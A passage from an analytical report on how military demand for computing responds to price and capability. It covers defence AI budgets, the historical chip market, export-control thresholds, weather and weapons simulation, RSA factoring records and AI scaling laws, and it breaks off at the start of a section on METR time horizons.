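Data centres on military land are another source of confusion. *The Army wants to build a better data center* (Myers, 2026) reported in June that the Army had received 200 proposals after asking industry for ideas, and that it was going ahead with data centres among other projects. The same month, House appropriators added language to their defence bill requiring scrutiny of proposed data centres on bases (Picon, 2026, *Appropriators weigh in on data centers, minerals loan*). If a private company pays for a data centre on a base and sells most of the capacity to civilian customers, the base has supplied land, but the armed forces may have gained little computing power.

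The war with Iran put some of the strongest pressure on military AI spending in 2026. In *The Pentagon's AI Strategy Has a Funding Problem*, Lackey (2026) explains that commands buy most of their AI software with operation and maintenance money, which also pays for training, repairs and flying hours. By May the war had added at least $29 billion in unbudgeted costs, and the Navy's senior officer said he was already cutting exercises, flight hours and recruit training. In June the White House requested $67.1 billion in emergency defence money, including $17.3 billion for operating costs but nothing specifically for AI software.

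Lackey discloses in the article that he works for Onebrief, which sells AI planning software to these commands. His proposal that Congress create a dedicated fund for such software would benefit his employer. His explanation of how the commands are funded is still plausible, because it rests on budget rules and the testimony of officials who do not sell software. When a war empties the account that pays for AI, a command may cut its use just as AI gets cheaper. An economist who looked only at price and quantity would wrongly conclude that lower prices had reduced demand.

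### From most of the chip market to a sliver

The armed forces once dominated the market for the chips that this equipment depends on. An integrated circuit puts many electronic components on one piece of silicon, and in 1962 American defence and space programmes bought every one that American firms made. Missile guidance needed small, light and reliable circuits, and the government would pay $50 each when ordinary businesses would not. *International Diffusion of Technology* (Tilton, 1971) provides the figures below, except for the last column, which multiplies the book's total by its defence share.

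| Year | Average price | US production | Defence share | Defence purchases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1962 | $50.00 | $4 million | 100% | $4 million |
| 1964 | $18.50 | $41 million | 85% | $35 million |
| 1966 | $5.05 | $148 million | 53% | $78 million |
| 1968 | $2.33 | $312 million | 37% | $115 million |

Military spending on these circuits rose nearly thirtyfold in six years, but the military share fell by almost two-thirds because civilian demand grew faster. If defence buyers paid the average price, their purchases rose from about 80,000 circuits a year to about 50 million.

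Dividing one change by the other gives an apparent elasticity of about 2.1, which would be a strong Jevons effect, but there are good reasons to distrust this estimate. The circuits of 1968 could do much more than those of 1962, and the United States had meanwhile built a new generation of missiles, sent men into space and gone to war in Vietnam. Defence buyers probably paid more than the average price for parts that had to survive a launch, so the table overstates how many they bought. Heavy military buying also helped cause the fall in price, because manufacturers learned to make circuits cheaply by filling those orders.

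According to the Semiconductor Industry Association, the American trade body, governments bought about 1% of the roughly $440 billion of chips sold worldwide in 2020. That is about $4.4 billion, compared with American defence purchases of around $0.9 billion in 1968, in 2020 prices. The later figure is several times larger, but it includes other countries and civilian agencies. It also misses a good deal, because a chip inside a server that an air force buys from a computer company counts as a sale to the computer industry. Military spending on chips has probably grown modestly in real terms since the 1960s. The computing power that money buys has grown enormously, and the military share of the market has shrunk to almost nothing.

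AI has not reversed this. At the rate Epoch AI estimates for Anthropic's compute spending in the third quarter of 2026, the company would spend the equivalent of the entire $46.0 billion request in about fourteen months. If the Department of Defense received the full request, it would be a large customer for accelerators, comparable to a leading AI developer for about a year, but it could not steer the industry as it did in 1962, and Nvidia does not have to design its chips for missiles.

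Armed forces benefit from making up only a small share of spending on chips, because civilian buyers now pay for most of the research that improves them and defence ministries can buy the results.

### China and France

China publishes its defence budget as a single figure, without a breakdown for computing, so researchers have used the purchasing notices that units of the People's Liberation Army (PLA) post online. *Harnessed Lightning* (Fedasiuk, Melot and Murphy, 2021), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, examined 343 AI-related equipment contracts from 2020 and estimated that the PLA was spending more than $1.6 billion a year on AI-related systems and equipment. That was a little under 1% of the official defence budget, and more than the $874 million that the US Department of Defense requested for AI in fiscal 2022, though the two figures cover different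 things.

The estimate is old, and it covers whole AI systems, such as autonomous vehicles and surveillance tools, rather than computing power alone. It also relies on what the PLA chose to publish, and secret contracts could make the true figure much higher. A follow-up study from the same centre, *Silicon Twist* (2022), identified 97 AI chips in public purchasing records, nearly all of them designed by American companies. That many chips would fill only a small part of one data centre, so the records plainly miss most of what the PLA uses. They help identify suppliers, but they can't be used to measure how much compute China's armed forces have or how their purchases respond to price.

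France is more open about its spending. When the government announced its defence AI agency in March 2024, it promised about €300 million a year, out of roughly €2 billion for military AI between 2024 and 2030. The annual sum was about 0.6% of that year's defence budget. It covers staff, research and software as well as machines such as Asgard, and the ministry has not published a separate figure for computing.

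France gave a missing capability, rather than a lower price, as its reason for buying Asgard. We would learn more about its demand from whether it buys a second machine or a larger one, but Asgard is too new for anyone to know that yet.

### What it would take to measure a defence elasticity

No one has published a price elasticity of demand for military compute, and the figures above are not enough to calculate one. The AI Arsenal budget line went from zero in fiscal 2026 to a request for $4.2 billion in fiscal 2027, so its percentage increase is undefined. Older figures, where they exist, usually give amounts of money without the number of chips or computing hours it bought.

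Better records would not be enough, because the price of compute is only one of several things that changed. Suppose a ministry's spending on AI compute doubles while the price falls to a tenth. It now buys twenty times as much, which gives an elasticity of 1.3 if the lower price caused the whole increase. But if a rival's build-up would have led the ministry to triple its purchases even at the old price, cheaper compute accounts for a factor of only about 6.7, and the elasticity is 0.8. The first estimate is above one and the second is below it, and the ministry's accounts can't settle which is right because nobody can observe what it would have bought if the rival had not built up.

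Improving quality makes it hard to isolate the effect of price on ministries' AI purchases, as it did with OpenRouter's customers. A ministry might have bought far more AI between 2022 and 2026 even if the price had not changed.

Armed forces now buy such a small share of accelerators that their orders barely affect the world price, so researchers can treat the price as outside their control. This mostly removes a difficulty from the 1960s, when military orders were large enough to affect prices. Researchers still need to find a price change that reached some military users and not others, while all of them faced the same enemies and had access to the same models.

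Staggered contract dates could help researchers measure how a defence department's use of computing responds to price. If a department negotiated a 40% cut in the hourly price of accelerators, and its commands moved to the new terms as their old contracts expired on dates set years before, some commands would pay the lower price for some months while others still paid the higher one. A researcher could then compare how many hours each group used. Demirer and colleagues did something close to this with providers on OpenRouter, but commands cannot take each other's customers, so switching would not inflate the result.

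Exchange rates offer a second way to estimate how European ministries respond to prices. An American accelerator priced in dollars becomes cheaper for France when the euro rises, which has little to do with Russian troop movements. The method needs data on many purchases because currencies usually move by several per cent in a year, while AI prices move by far more. A ministry that fixes its budget in advance may not respond to exchange rates at all.

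A defence department could also run its own experiment. Many large organisations charge their units for time on a shared computer. If the department lowered that charge for a randomly chosen half of its units, any difference in use between the two halves would come from the price alone. It would have to let units move money between accounts during the trial, or the result would only reproduce the fixed-budget effect.

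Each of these designs needs a record of every purchase over several years, listing the type of chip, hours used, price paid, classification level and purpose. The record should also include requests the department turned down, because a unit waiting in a queue wants more computing time than it uses. Defence departments hold at least some of this information, and much of it is secret for good reasons. A department could analyse the data itself and publish only the elasticity, which would reveal little about how it uses its machines.

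Even a good study of this kind would mainly cover users who already have access to a cleared machine. Decisions to build new secure data centres are rarer and involve much more money. A researcher would need data on decades of such decisions, or from many similar countries, to separate the effect of price from other influences.

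## Weapons simulation, weather forecasting and codebreaking

Budgets and contracts show how much computing power a ministry bought but are poor evidence of what it achieved. The oldest military uses of computing are easier to judge, because some have produced decades of results that outsiders can check. A temperature forecast can be compared with the measured temperature within days, and anyone can check the claimed factorization of an encryption key with one multiplication.

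### What ten times as much compute achieved

*The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) gathered records of performance and compute in five fields. For each, it estimated how much performance improved when compute rose tenfold, and how much of the variation in performance was associated with variation in compute.

| Field | Gain from ten times the compute | Share of variation explained |
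|---|---|---|
| Chess programs | 242 rating points | 88% |
| Go programs | 246 rating points | 49% |
| Temperature forecasts | Three-day error falls by a third of a degree Fahrenheit | 73–94% |
| Predicting protein structures | 6.7 points out of 100 | 87% |
| Offshore oil exploration (BP) | 43 percentage points more successful wells | 85% |

These are logarithmic returns. Economists usually assume that returns diminish more slowly, with output growing as a fixed power of an input, such as its square root.

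Chess shows why the computing needed grows so quickly. A program looks ahead through the possible moves and evaluates the positions it reaches. If each player always has ten moves to choose from, looking four moves ahead means evaluating 10,000 positions, and looking six ahead means evaluating a million, a hundred times as many.

Whether returns look logarithmic also depends on the scale. Chess ratings are themselves logarithmic, since a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one. A gain of 242 points multiplies a program's odds against a fixed opponent by four, so a program that was evenly matched would then score about 80%. Measured in odds, the return to compute follows a power of about 0.6, which still diminishes, but much more slowly than the return in rating points. The odds matter more to someone who only wants to beat a particular rival.

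The last column of the table needs careful interpretation. Chess programmers improved their methods over the same decades in which their machines got faster, so a statistical fit can include gains from better methods in its estimate of compute's effect. Thompson and colleagues themselves cite a finding that a modern chess program could have played at the level of Garry Kasparov, the world champion, on a single personal computer from 1994. Deep Blue, the supercomputer that beat him later that decade, could examine 200 million positions a second.

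The oil estimate is the least reliable. It uses data from only one company, BP, because the researchers had too little data for two others and distrusted the data for a fourth. They also estimate that harder drilling lowered the success rate by 14 percentage points a year as the easy sites ran out. BP's computing power grew about 200,000-fold between 1999 and 2020. At 43 points per tenfold increase, that growth would have added about 230 points to its success rate, while harder drilling would have removed about 290. Because these two estimated effects are so large and nearly cancel out, a small error in one would greatly change the other. The protein estimate is also weak because it relies on only five models.

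Weather has the best data of the three practical fields, and armed forces have always needed it.

### Weather forecasts

The average error in US temperature forecasts for three days ahead fell from 5.8°F in 1972 to 3.0°F in 2017. Over those 45 years, the computing power of the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), which runs the US weather service, grew by about 48% a year, or roughly 50-million-fold in total. If each tenfold increase in computing power cut the error by a third of a degree Fahrenheit (about 0.2°C), the nearly eight tenfold increases in this period would account for 2.6°F of the 2.8°F improvement.

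A tenfold increase took about six years at that pace. The cost of computing fell nearly as fast over much of the period, so NOAA could have paid for most of the growth from a fairly steady hardware budget.

Logarithmic returns can justify a new supercomputer if enough people benefit from each small gain. A third of a degree is a small improvement, but it benefits everyone who uses the forecast. Thompson and colleagues cite an estimate that forecasts are worth $31.5 billion a year to the US economy.

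Weather forecasters use most of their compute for finer detail. They divide the atmosphere into blocks and calculate how conditions in each block affect its neighbours. Doubling the resolution takes about eight times the computation. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts shrank its blocks from 210 kilometres across in 1979 to 9 kilometres in 2016. Shrinking them to 1 kilometre, with finer vertical detail and more detailed physics, would take about 2,000 times the compute. Forecasters also run ensembles of many forecasts, which can multiply the computation by another 50 to 100.

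Armed forces often want more local detail in weather forecasts than civilians do. In 1999 a US House of Representatives committee compared a global model with 75-mile resolution, which ran on an ordinary workstation, with the 30-mile models that commanders used for tactical planning. The tactical models' resolution was two and a half times finer, but they needed at least fifty times the computing speed.

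AI has since greatly reduced the computing power needed for each forecast. A physics-based model has to solve its equations every time it runs. An AI model learns from decades of past weather how one state of the atmosphere leads to the next, so it needs a lot of compute during training but very little afterwards. GraphCast, which Google DeepMind published in 2023, produces a ten-day global forecast in under a minute on a single machine. In tests by its developers, GraphCast beat the European Centre's leading physics-based model on most measures. Since February 2025 the European Centre has run its own AI model alongside the physics-based one.

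The 45,000-fold speed-up that Generous and colleagues cite comes from a model of this kind, and it does not mean that forecasts became more accurate. At the old rate of a third of a degree per tenfold increase in compute, a 45,000-fold increase would have removed about 1.5 degrees of error, half of what was left in 2017. Running a fast model more often does not do this, because extra runs improve neither the model's training nor forecasters' knowledge of the current state of the atmosphere, and its accuracy depends on both.

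AI forecasts also still depend on weather supercomputers. Most of these models were trained on a reconstruction of past weather that a physics-based model helped produce, and most start from an estimate of current atmospheric conditions that similar software assembles from satellite, balloon and ship observations. A small navy can now run a global forecast on one computer, provided someone else keeps supplying that estimate. A state that already had a weather supercomputer gains less, mainly repeat runs that need less computing.

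### The search for a dangerous amount of compute

A weather service can use even a small increase in computing power. American export officials in the 1990s hoped that each military job instead required a minimum level of computing power. If so, the United States could freely sell computers below that level and withhold faster ones.

Officials rated computers in MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second. They calculated the rating from a machine's design rather than by timing the machine on real work, so a computer with a high rating could still run a particular program slowly. In 1992 they defined a supercomputer as any computer rated above 195 MTOPS.

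The Departments of Commerce and Defense commissioned *Building on the Basics*, a 1995 Stanford University study by Seymour Goodman, Peter Wolcott and Grey Burkhart. It compared the slowest computer that could do each important military job with the machines that foreign buyers could get anyway. A useful export limit had to lie between the two, because officials could not enforce a limit below what the market supplied, and a limit above what the jobs required would not keep foreign buyers from getting computers that could do them.

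By the mid-1990s, computers that were beyond export control were already nearly as powerful as those used for many American national security applications. According to the House Select Committee's *High Performance Computers*, the Stanford researchers judged that machines of 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS were beyond control in 1995 and that those of 7,000 would be by 1997. They found that many of the security applications ran at about 7,000 MTOPS, and at 10,000 or above. In 1996 the government let civilian buyers in China and Russia buy computers of up to 7,000 MTOPS without a licence, and military buyers up to 2,000.

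Representative Christopher Cox's committee was investigating the transfer of American technology to China. It counted the US defence applications then running in each band of computer speed. The bands differ in width, so the last column gives each count divided by the width of its band.

| Speed in MTOPS | Number of applications | Applications per 1,000 MTOPS |
|---|---|---|
| Below 2,000 | 61 | 30.5 |
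| 2,000 to 7,000 | 24 | 4.8 |
| 7,000 to 10,000 | 8 | 2.7 |
| 10,000 to 20,000 | 30 | 3.0 |
| 20,000 to 30,000 | 47 | 4.7 |
| Above 30,000 | 22 | – |

This is weak evidence for a threshold. Applications become less common above 2,000 MTOPS and are then spread fairly evenly up to 30,000. The counts are also based on the computers people were using, which may have been faster than the work required. A cluster at some speed might mean only that several laboratories had bought the same model.

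The committee also criticised the Stanford study for calling machines below 7,000 MTOPS uncontrollable without estimating what it would cost to control them. The study had not assessed whether countries of concern could use fast computers for weapons either, although the government had asked for this. Goodman acknowledged that the government's data were too poor for such an assessment. These are fair criticisms, but the committee had no better way to find a limit. It conceded that researchers will use whatever extra speed they can get, and that many programs run on slower machines if the user accepts less detail and a longer wait.

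Goodman and Wolcott followed up in 1998, with Patrick Homer, in *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy*. The study set three conditions for effective controls: an important security problem must require a fast computer, a country of concern must have the skill to pursue it, and the computer must have features that make control possible. They found many military applications but few that strongly met all three conditions. They concluded that hardware controls were still viable, though much weaker than before. When the Bureau of Export Administration, the Commerce Department agency responsible for the controls, released the study, it said that the 1995 forecast had come true and computers above 2,000 MTOPS were widely available.

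Manufacturers were by then linking cheap processors together to reach high speeds. *U.S. Export Control Policy in the High Performance Computer Sector* (Johnston 1998) recounts that an industry association had complained as early as 1993 that buyers could upgrade workstations into supercomputers like "a Lego set". The government kept raising the limit, which reached 190,000 MTOPS for China and Russia in 2002, nearly a thousand times the speed that had defined a supercomputer ten years earlier (McLoughlin and Fergusson 2006, *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*). In January 2001 President Clinton backed an end to the controls because they lacked a meaningful standard, and kept them only because the law required it. By 2004 most new desktop computers ran at between 6,000 and 12,000 MTOPS, the range in which the Stanford researchers had looked for a threshold.

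### Nuclear weapons without explosive tests

The committee worried most about nuclear weapons, but a single threshold suits them poorly. Scientists designed the first ones with slide rules, as McLoughlin and Fergusson point out, so withholding supercomputers could not prevent a state from building a basic weapon.

Simulation matters more to states that already have advanced warheads and no longer test them by exploding them. Parts age, and engineers sometimes replace them with parts made from different materials or in a different factory. Since American testing ended in 1992, simulation has helped American engineers judge whether a changed warhead would still work. They first simulate an old test and compare the output with the recorded result. A good match is weaker evidence the more the current warhead differs from anything its designers tested.

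Test data can greatly reduce the computing power a state needs. For advanced and ageing warheads, the House Select Committee put the requirement at no more than 10,000 MTOPS for a state with ample test data, and at more than a million for a state with none. It is much harder to replace test data with computing power. McLoughlin and Fergusson note that computing capacity alone is not enough, because simulation programs rely on data from real explosions. Without such data, a faster computer may produce more detailed results that are still wrong.

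The committee estimated that a full three-dimensional simulation required a million MTOPS, very roughly a trillion operations a second. A single modern accelerator exceeds that, and El Capitan is nearly two million times as fast as the committee's figure. If additional computing power had stopped being useful at that level, the United States would have had little reason to build El Capitan.

Finer detail quickly uses up extra computing speed. Halving the width of the blocks in a three-dimensional simulation makes eight times as many blocks, and the program usually has to halve its time steps too, so the work grows sixteenfold. If Livermore used all of its increase in speed for finer detail, its blocks would be about 37 times smaller in each direction. In practice the gain in detail is smaller, because some of the speed goes to better physics and ensembles.

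There is no public measure of how much confidence this has added. The directors of the American weapons laboratories report every year on whether the stockpile needs a return to explosive testing. From the late 1990s into the 2020s they kept reporting that it did not, while their fastest machines went from about a trillion operations a second to more than a quintillion. The public record doesn't show whether the extra compute was unnecessary or whether ageing warheads needed ever more of it to support the same conclusion.

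### Codebreaking and longer keys

Codebreaking offers much clearer measurements. RSA, an encryption method from 1977, protects messages with a public key that contains the product of two large secret prime numbers. Multiplying the primes is easy, but factoring the product to recover them is very hard. Anyone who manages it can read the messages or forge the key owner's signature. A key's length is the number of binary digits, or bits, in the product.

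The fastest publicly known way to factor such numbers on ordinary computers is the number field sieve. In its first stage, many machines search separately for useful relations between numbers. In the second, a closely connected group of machines combines the relations in one enormous set of equations. For a number N, the leading formula for the total work is:

work ≈ exp[1.923 × (ln N)^(1/3) × (ln ln N)^(2/3)]

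Here ln is the natural logarithm, and N is roughly 2 raised to the number of bits. The table starts from 829 bits, the public record between 2020 and 2026.

| Key length in bits | Work compared with the row above | Work compared with 829 bits |
|---|---|---|
| 829 | – | 1 |
| 896 | 6.7 times | 6.7 |
| 1,024 | 30 times | 200 |
| 2,048 | 1.2 billion times | 230 billion |

The formula omits smaller terms, memory limits and the time needed to move data between machines, so the last row is accurate only to within an order of magnitude. The formula is more accurate when comparing numbers of similar size. According to the anonymous monitoring site *Is RSA broken?* (2026), the team that held the record in 2020 used about 900 processor-core years to factor a 795-bit number and about 2,700 to factor the 829-bit one. That is a threefold increase, compared with the 2.7-fold increase the formula gives.

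Two people broke that record in September 2026. Eric Lu of the AI company Cognition factored an 862-bit number, and 16 days later Stephen Weis of Anthropic factored an 896-bit one (Ivezic, 2026, *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*). In *RSA-896*, Weis (2026) credits Claude, Anthropic's model, with helping and prints both factors so that anyone can check the result by multiplying them. It was less clear at first whether Lu had used AI. Scientific American reported that he seemed not to have, while noting conflicting accounts from Devin, Cognition's AI agent, but *Is RSA broken?* lists his result as AI-assisted. In November Lu factored another number, one bit shorter than Weis's.

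Weis's calculation took about 30 GPU-years over ten days, using up to 2,048 GPUs that were idle between other jobs. *Claudeが2048台のGPUで因数分解したRSA-896の話* (technews, 2026) summarises his longer account, which explains that Claude adapted existing factoring software to run on GPUs and managed the work. Claude did not make the number field sieve meaningfully faster. The 829-bit record had stood for more than six years while the world's stock of GPUs grew enormously, so a shortage of compute is unlikely to explain the delay. Using the GPUs also required skilled, tedious work to convert the software, and AI agents made that work easier to get done.

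By the formula, a 1,024-bit key would take about 900 GPU-years to break. At an assumed $3 per GPU-hour, that would cost roughly $24 million, which a large intelligence agency could easily afford. Weis considers such keys vulnerable to many organisations with data-centre fleets. A 2,048-bit key would take about a trillion GPU-years. The world's AI chips are together equivalent to some 15 million H100s. If they could share the task perfectly, and Weis's GPUs were about as fast as an H100, they would break a 1,024-bit key in about half an hour and a 2,048-bit key in about 70,000 years.

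Codebreaking also has logarithmic returns to compute. In this range, each tenfold increase in compute adds between about 80 and 110 bits to the longest number a codebreaker can factor. Factoring a 1,100-bit number is useless against an opponent who uses 2,048 bits, so extra compute has military value only once it reaches the key length the opponent has chosen. Doubling the key from 1,024 to 2,048 bits makes its owner's slowest routine calculation take about eight times as long, but it multiplies the attacker's work by 1.2 billion. If hardware prices fell by a factor of 1.5 a year, an attacker with a fixed budget would need about half a century to catch up.

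Defenders watch factoring records to judge which key sizes are still safe. Nadia Heninger, a member of the team that set the 2020 record, told SciTechDaily that regular records are necessary for updating recommended key sizes. Current practice already calls for keys of at least 2,048 bits. Publicly breaking a short key also helps persuade the owners of other short keys to replace them.

Better mathematics can undo the advantage of a longer key. The number field sieve replaced the quadratic sieve as the best way to factor very large numbers. Based on the leading formulas for the two methods, the newer one cuts the work on a 2,048-bit key by a factor of about 800 million, which is almost as much as doubling the key length increases it.

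Something similar may have just happened to another part of cryptography. On 2 December 2026 the US National Security Agency (NSA) called for a faster move to new encryption after private warnings from AI companies (Sabin, 2026, *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings*). Three days later Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement that researchers at both companies, while testing unreleased models, had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). The companies did not name the affected methods and said there was no immediate threat to the public.

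*NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda, who inferred that the problem lies in common forms of elliptic-curve cryptography, a different method from RSA, and that RSA might serve as a stopgap. Matthew Prince, head of the internet company Cloudflare, who had been briefed on the findings, advised people to assume that both methods were affected. The figures for 2,048-bit keys therefore apply only to the number field sieve and do not guarantee that RSA will remain secure.

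The replacement is post-quantum cryptography, methods meant to resist both future quantum computers and ordinary ones. According to the joint statement, the new weaknesses do not affect the American standards for it. But Anthropic's models had found a separate quantum attack on the kind of mathematics behind two of those standards. The Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) concluded that this attack would currently take vastly more computation than earlier attacks that are already impractical.

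The group still took the result seriously because, if designers enlarged the standards in a certain way, security against quantum computers would rise much more slowly than cryptographers had believed. Larger keys, the defender's usual response, would then add less safety. The group recommends using the highest security level an application can support, combining methods that rest on different mathematics, and building systems so that their owners can quickly replace any one method.

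### Where extra compute still helps

Most of the tasks with a real computing threshold are those with a deadline. The House Select Committee reported that processing map data fast enough to support operations could take up to 24,000 MTOPS, while planning work without a deadline needed less than 4,600. Some radar processing took between 32,000 and 115,000. A slower computer could do the same arithmetic, but a moving target would be gone by the time it finished. Once the computer is fast enough, extra speed helps only if the user wants to follow more targets or see them in more detail.

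Weather forecasting has no such point, and its logarithmic returns have lasted for decades. Warhead simulation probably behaves similarly, since finer detail takes just as much computing power there, but nobody can confirm this from public data. The gains in both also last, because neither the atmosphere nor an ageing warhead adapts to a better computer.

Longer keys can protect a state's new messages from codebreaking, but not messages that an opponent has already copied. The NSA warned that adversaries are already storing encrypted messages to read once they have the means. Some military equipment also has its encryption built in for its whole working life. An agency that buys compute to break codes will get the most from it against stored messages and equipment with fixed encryption, provided the messages are still worth reading when it breaks the key.

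## Training compute and the capability of AI models

Weather services bought more compute and then checked how much their forecasts improved, but AI developers try to predict the benefit beforehand, because a large training run costs too much to repeat if the results are disappointing. They train many small models, record each one's compute and performance, and fit a formula, called a scaling law, that predicts the error of a much larger model.

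### The Chinchilla formula of 2022

A language model learns by predicting the next token in a text. It gives every possible token a probability. Its error is usually measured as the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave the token that actually came next, averaged over a large body of text. A model that always gave the right token a probability of 10% would have an error of 2.3, and perfect prediction would give an error of zero.

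The best-known scaling law came from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind in 2022 and takes its name from Chinchilla, a model the researchers built to test it. They first trained more than 400 models with between 70 million and about 16 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. Their formula has three parts:

error = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

Here N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the part that more compute cannot remove, because human writing is not fully predictable and even an ideal model would often give the right word a low probability. The model-size term, A / N^α, shrinks as the model grows, and the data term, B / D^β, shrinks as the model trains on more text. The researchers estimated E, A, B, α and β from their experiments.

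Training takes about six FLOPs per parameter per token, so total compute, C, is roughly 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens. With a fixed budget, a developer has to choose between a larger model and more text. If an enormous model were trained on little text, the model-size term in the predicted loss would be tiny and the data term large, so the best choice keeps the two in balance. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) shows that the best ratio of tokens to parameters stays almost constant as budgets grow, because the exponents α and β are nearly equal. That ratio is about 20, according to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026). With a hundred times the compute, the best choice should therefore be ten times the parameters and ten times the text.

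If developers always choose the best split, the error depends on compute alone. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, use this version:

error = 1.7 + 1070 × C^(−0.155)

The table applies it to three budgets, each a hundred times the one before.

| Training compute (FLOPs) | Parameters | Training tokens | Predicted error | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
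| 10^21 | 2.9 billion | 58 billion | 2.29 | – |
| 10^23 | 29 billion | 580 billion | 1.99 | 0.30 |
| 10^25 | 290 billion | 5.8 trillion | 1.84 | 0.15 |

Models trained with 10^21, 10^23 and 10^25 FLOPs typically give the right token a probability of about 10%, 14% and 16%, respectively. The second step takes a hundred times as much additional compute as the first and yields half the improvement. At the floor on loss, the probability would be 18%, and no amount of compute could raise it further.

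Developers no longer follow the recipe closely. A ratio of 20 gives the lowest error for a given training budget but doesn't account for the cost of running the finished model, so many developers train a smaller model on far more text. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt, also found that the formula's published constants conflicted with the results of the original researchers' two other methods. The formula covers only the first stage of training, on existing text. Leading models now also go through reinforcement learning, in which they attempt tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. The formula is therefore unsuitable for predicting what a 2026 model can do, but it makes the argument for saturation easy to follow.

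### How a $1,000 budget could catch up

Gundlach and colleagues argue that developers with little money will end up with models nearly as good as the best. In their simulation, two developers start with $1,000 each, enough for about 10^20 FLOPs. Every year, at no cost to either developer, better chips provide 1.4 times as much compute per dollar and better methods make each FLOP 2.8 times as effective. One developer keeps spending $1,000 on each training run, while the other multiplies its budget by about 3.6 every year, a rate that Gundlach and colleagues derive from the growth of the largest training runs between 2010 and 2022.

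These figures, worked out from their formulas, show the gap between the two models' errors.

| Years from the start | Growing budget | Gap in predicted error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $3,600 | 0.12 |
| 3.3 | $70,000 | 0.20 |
| 5 | $580,000 | 0.18 |
| 10 | $340 million | 0.09 |
| 15 | $200 billion | 0.03 |

The gap peaks after a little over three years. By year 15 the big spender pays $200 billion for a training run, but its lead is only about a quarter of what it was after one year. The lead shrinks because both errors are falling towards the same floor of 1.7. The big spender gets close to the floor early and has little left to gain, while free improvements keep reducing the small developer's error. The timing depends heavily on the exponent. With the exponent from an older scaling law, published in 2020, the peak comes after about ten years. But the gap eventually narrows as long as the floor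 is the same for both and the free improvements continue.

The argument is stronger for someone who only needs to run a model. Gundlach and colleagues assume that the size of model a fixed budget can run grows ninefold each year, based on the slowest of several estimates of how fast running costs fall. Since a model with ten times the parameters corresponds to about a hundred times the training compute, this user catches up much faster than one who has to train a model, and can eventually run the best model available. A defence ministry is in this position if developers are willing to sell it trained models or release them.

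A small gap in error may not mean a small gap in ability. Gundlach and colleagues give a formula for how much text an ideal observer would need to tell, with 95% confidence, which of two models predicts it better. At the peak of the simulation, the observer would need about 13 tokens. In year 15 the two models are much closer, but the observer would still need only about 80 tokens, a short paragraph, to tell them apart.

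They also converted error into scores on a multiple-choice test and found the same rise and fall. When they required two or five correct answers in a row, the richer developer's lead lasted longer. Their evidence from real models is mixed. The best cheap models had been catching up with the best models overall, but when they used model size as a proxy for training compute, the gap seemed to stay constant or grow.

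The simulation assumes that every model learns from the same body of human text. Gundlach and colleagues are unsure whether the simulation holds for models that learn from their own attempts or from synthetic data. They also say that error may be a poor guide to relative performance in competitive settings. Both exceptions matter a good deal to armed forces, which have to compete with adversaries.

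### Why small errors matter in long tasks

Suppose a model gets each step of a task right with probability p, and a single mistake ruins the whole task. Its chance of completing n steps is p^n, which falls to one half at

n = ln(0.5) / ln(p)

A model with 99% accuracy per step has an even chance of completing about 69 steps without an error. At 99.9% accuracy, that rises to about 693 steps. On a test of single steps, the improvement would be less than one percentage point, so a buyer might conclude that the model had stopped getting better. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) use this in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* to argue that investment in compute may still be worthwhile when scores on short tests level off.

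Returns to compute still diminish under this formula. Suppose, for illustration, that mistakes per step fall in proportion to the part of the Chinchilla error above the floor. Ten times the compute would then cut mistakes by 30% and make the longest feasible task about 1.4 times as long. Doubling the length would take nearly 90 times the compute. Because mistakes compound across steps, reducing them can keep lengthening feasible tasks indefinitely, but each extension takes far more compute than the last. If some mistakes per step are as impossible to remove as the floor in the Chinchilla formula, task length also has a limit.

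Sinha and colleagues tested the idea with a simple task. They gave each model a list of common five-letter words, each paired with a whole number between −99 and 99. On every turn the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task needs no planning or outside knowledge, so any failure comes from carrying out the steps.

Sinha and colleagues tested two families of open-weight models with between 4 and 32 billion parameters. All but the smallest model in each family were nearly perfect on the first step, but even the best, with 32 billion parameters, was less than 50% likely to still be right after 15 turns. Larger models stayed accurate for considerably more turns than smaller ones, and the benefit of size did not appear to diminish. Sinha and colleagues did not fit a scaling law, because each family had at most four sizes, too few to fit one reliably.

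Accuracy also fell as the task went on, contrary to the simple formula. To find out why, the researchers replaced some of a model's earlier answers with wrong ones. The more wrong answers they inserted, the worse the model did on the hundredth turn, and larger models were just as vulnerable. Models trained to write out their reasoning before answering did not have this problem. A different kind of training and more compute at the time of use therefore fixed the fault, while the extra training compute that goes into a larger model did not.

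In another test, models had to add up as many numbers as possible in one go while staying at least 80% accurate. OpenAI's GPT-5 managed 2,176 and Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet 432. If each model's accuracy per step was constant, it was about 99.99% for GPT-5 and 99.95% for Sonnet, so a difference of 0.04 percentage points made GPT-5's limit five times as high as Sonnet's.

An ordinary computer program would do all of these sums without a mistake. Sinha and colleagues accept that success on them is necessary but not sufficient for long real-world tasks, and their scoring gives no credit to a model that notices and corrects an error. The experiment shows that a tiny loss of accuracy can matter enormously, but it does not show how much accuracy a given amount of compute adds, because the developers of the strongest models do not publish comparable figures for their training compute.

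### Time horizons

METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI, measures how long a task AI models can complete. It pays skilled people to do tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. It then estimates the task length, in human working time, at which a model has a 50% chance of success, and calls this the model's 50% time horizon. A two-hour horizon therefore refers to tasks that take people two hours, which the model usually finishes much faster.

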